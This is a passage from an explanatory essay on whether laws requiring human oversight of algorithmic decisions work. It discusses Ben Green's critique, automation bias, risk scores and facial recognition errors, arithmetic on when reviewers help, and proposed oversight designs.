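The most developed criticism of these laws comes from Ben Green, who with Chen also ran the experiments on risk scores for defendants. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize that a human must keep discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

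Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, because an agency can add an employee who approves everything. They also don't cover most of the publicly controversial tools, such as risk scores in courts, where a human already makes the final decision. A right to human review afterward puts the burden of seeking review on people already harmed by a bad decision, and many of them won't know about the right or have the means to use it.

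Giving officials discretion doesn't solve the problem, because they often use it badly. Judges have tended to override recommendations to release people, and police can make the opposite mistake of trusting the algorithm too much. When officers in London reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system, they judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

Policies that require "meaningful" input usually call for reviewers to have the authority to disagree, to understand the algorithm and to avoid relying on it too much. Judges already have that authority. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies partly on reviewers' awareness of automation bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a plain warning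 that a system might lead to discrimination made no detectable difference to how closely professionals followed the system.

Green's second criticism is that oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, if they also used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough.

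Oversight can also move the blame to people with little power. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a poor investigation. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to supply and use such a system.

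People who use an algorithm usually decide less accurately than the algorithm alone but more accurately than they would without it, so the seriousness of the first criticism depends on what the law changes. Green's second criticism applies mainly when an agency would otherwise leave decisions to its staff, but the promise of human oversight persuades people to accept a tool they would have rejected. Accepting the tool could still improve decisions if it is sound and the staff did worse without it.

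### How token control could satisfy everyone

The experiments on adjustable models make Green's worry more serious, because they show how little control people need before they accept a model. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, approves everyone with at least 50, and lets its loan officers move any score by up to 2 points. An officer can then approve a refused applicant only if the score was at least 48, and refuse an approved one only if it was below 52. If scores are spread evenly, the officer can change the result for about 4% of applicants. With a limit of 10 points, the officer can change it for about 20%.

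If loan officers responded to the tighter limit as participants in the 2018 experiments did, the bank would have willing staff and could tell its customers that an employee had reviewed every application, although the employee had no power over 96% of the results. (The experiments had no cutoff of this kind, so officers might become frustrated once they noticed how seldom they could change anything.)

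The ICO's draft criteria would probably catch this arrangement, because the reviewer usually can't alter the decision. But oversight can also be token when reviewers have unlimited control and don't use it well. In the experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people who could change estimates freely were more confident but slightly less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust an estimate from the algorithm than a nearly identical one from a person. Such reviewers would have full legal authority and would say their work was going well.

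Organizations' reports of their own oversight may be a poor guide to how much oversight takes place. Among British organizations that use AI, 84% say they check its output and only 2% say they have no oversight, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). But when the ICO looked at recruitment, it concluded that many employers who automate hiring were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

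### Replies to the criticism

Defenders of oversight can argue that most of the failures come from untrained people working in badly designed arrangements. Green accepts that better design could help, but says how much is an open question. In his experiments with Chen, people did better when they made a prediction before seeing the model's.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a theory that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change what happens, know enough about the system and the situation, can control their own conduct, and have intentions that suit the role. Of these, training can improve knowledge and perhaps self-control. It is less likely to change intentions, such as the wish of Virginia's judges to be lenient with young defendants.

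Green's answer is that the task itself is unreasonable. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a share e of an algorithm's yes-or-no recommendations is wrong. A reviewer corrects a share k of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones. The final error rate is

e(1 − k) + (1 − e)s

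so the reviewer improves accuracy only when

k ÷ s > (1 − e) ÷ e

If the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer has to correct wrong answers at more than 9 times the rate at which they overturn right ones to reduce the overall error rate. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 19. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong answers and overturns 5% of the right ones has a ratio of 12. They would reduce the first algorithm's error rate from 10% to 8.5% but raise the second's from 5% to 6.75%. A reviewer who now reduces errors can therefore start adding them as the algorithm improves.

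The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which may be unfair to reviewers. A reviewer who prevents a few disasters could be worth having even if they introduce a larger number of small errors.

Another reply is that people sometimes have information the algorithm lacks. Green cites the Allegheny hotline workers, who had such information and made up for many faulty scores, as a counterexample to his own general claim. But most bail judges also had extra information and still did worse than an algorithm, so a law that only requires reviewers to have extra information isn't enough. An agency would have to show that the information helps its reviewers predict.

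The remaining argument for human oversight is that someone should answer for a decision even if a computer would have made it slightly more accurately. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, agrees that people want decisions that another person can justify to them, but doubts that reviewers can provide that justification. Companies give reviewers strict instructions and a heavy workload, so they are responsible for decisions they have little power over. Clyde adds that if a company employed enough people to examine each case properly, those people could make the decisions themselves.

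That last point goes too far, because an algorithm can help people who still decide every case, as it helped the laypeople who judged defendants. But the argument about power seems right. An Uber driver who lost his account needed someone who could explain why and restore it, and a reviewer who could only confirm his low rating would not have made the decision more accountable.

### Designs that might make oversight work

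Researchers have tested some ways of improving oversight, mostly in laboratories, while others are still proposals or are in use without good evidence.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Limiting the size of changes | Tested in forecasting experiments |
| Judging before seeing the algorithm's answer | Tested in experiments, with mixed results |
| Recording reasons for overrides | Tested in one forecasting experiment and already in use |
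| Requiring a supervisor's approval | In use in Allegheny County, though Green calls for evaluation |
| Auditing overrides by group | A proposal for agencies, though researchers have done it with past records |
| Planting errors to test reviewers | Common in experiments, and a suggestion for workplaces |
| Approving the tool and its oversight before use | A proposal |

Limiting how far people could change the model's output protected accuracy when they knew nothing that the model didn't. But a limit also stops people from correcting large errors, for which a reviewer is most needed. If a fault gives a reliable borrower a score of 20, an officer who can change scores by at most 10 points can raise it only to 30, and the bank still refuses the loan. A strict limit also seems incompatible with Article 14, under which the overseer must be able to reverse the output in any situation. A bank could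 instead let officers make small changes freely and require a reason and a colleague's agreement for larger ones. Officers would keep the power to override the model, but experimenters would need to check that this arrangement still discourages bad changes and that staff still accept the model.

**Recorded reasons.** In a forecasting experiment, requiring people to give a reason for changing the algorithm's forecast reduced harmful changes and preserved useful ones. The quality of the reason probably matters, and the two words that were enough in Kentucky may be too few. Requiring reasons only when someone disagrees with the algorithm also makes it easier to agree, which could increase automation bias. A fairer rule would also require reasons for a random sample of agreements.

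**Audits by group.** Green suggests that agencies track overrides to look for racial disparities. The Kentucky results show that a court should do this across judges as well as within each judge's cases. These audits need data on race or other sensitive traits. Orrick reports that the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect some kinds of bias, which may remove one obstacle in the EU. An audit finds a problem only after it has affected people, and a court may need many cases to tell a real disparity from chance.

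Counting overrides alone would be much less useful. In 2019 the ICO warned that an organization's decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show that they had really assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second condition matters because reviewers of a very accurate system should almost always agree with it. In the example above, the reviewer overrode 10.5% of the first algorithm's answers and 7.75% of the second's, but those figures alone don't show that the reviewer helped in one case and did harm in the other.

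**Planted errors.** An organization could measure k and s directly by mixing test cases with known answers into a reviewer's work, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one. It needs both kinds because someone who overrides 30% of all recommendations at random will also catch 30% of the planted errors. To test for bias, the organization could give reviewers matched cases that differ only in the applicant's apparent group. It would need many such cases. If reviewers caught 80% of 50 errors that harmed one group and 60% of 50 that harmed another, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

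The test has limits even when it is large enough. Managers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and reviewers who expect tests may be more careful than usual, though that could be a benefit if the tests continue. Managers also can't use planted errors to learn whether reviewers would notice a system that slightly favors one group among equally good candidates, because none of its recommendations would be wrong on its own.

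Under the AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly accepts 40% of false matches and they judge independently, both will accept 16%. But two people who look at the same pair of similar faces and trust the same system will often make the same mistake, so the figure could be close to 40%. The second person should at least not know what the first decided.

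Green's main proposal is to move oversight from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, are wrong however well people supervise them. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It could let a trustworthy algorithm make routine decisions mostly alone, but should keep an untrustworthy one out of decisions that need a great deal of discretion. In the remaining cases, the agency would have people use the algorithm only if evidence showed that it improved their decisions.

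To get that evidence, the agency would run experiments with laypeople, repeat them with the officials who will use the tool, and plan how to monitor them afterward. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to describe any new surveillance technology in a public report and get the city council's approval.

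Testing people and the tool together before use would have exposed several of the problems in the earlier experiments. Such tests might also mislead an agency, because laypeople with a short written profile know far less than an experienced hotline worker, and judges can change how they use a score over time. Even if testing reveals problems, a council might still approve a tool because it saves money. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, usefully adds that effective oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention creates. An agency could test for this by comparing past cases decided by staff alone, by the algorithm alone and by staff using the algorithm, and by reporting errors for each group of people affected.
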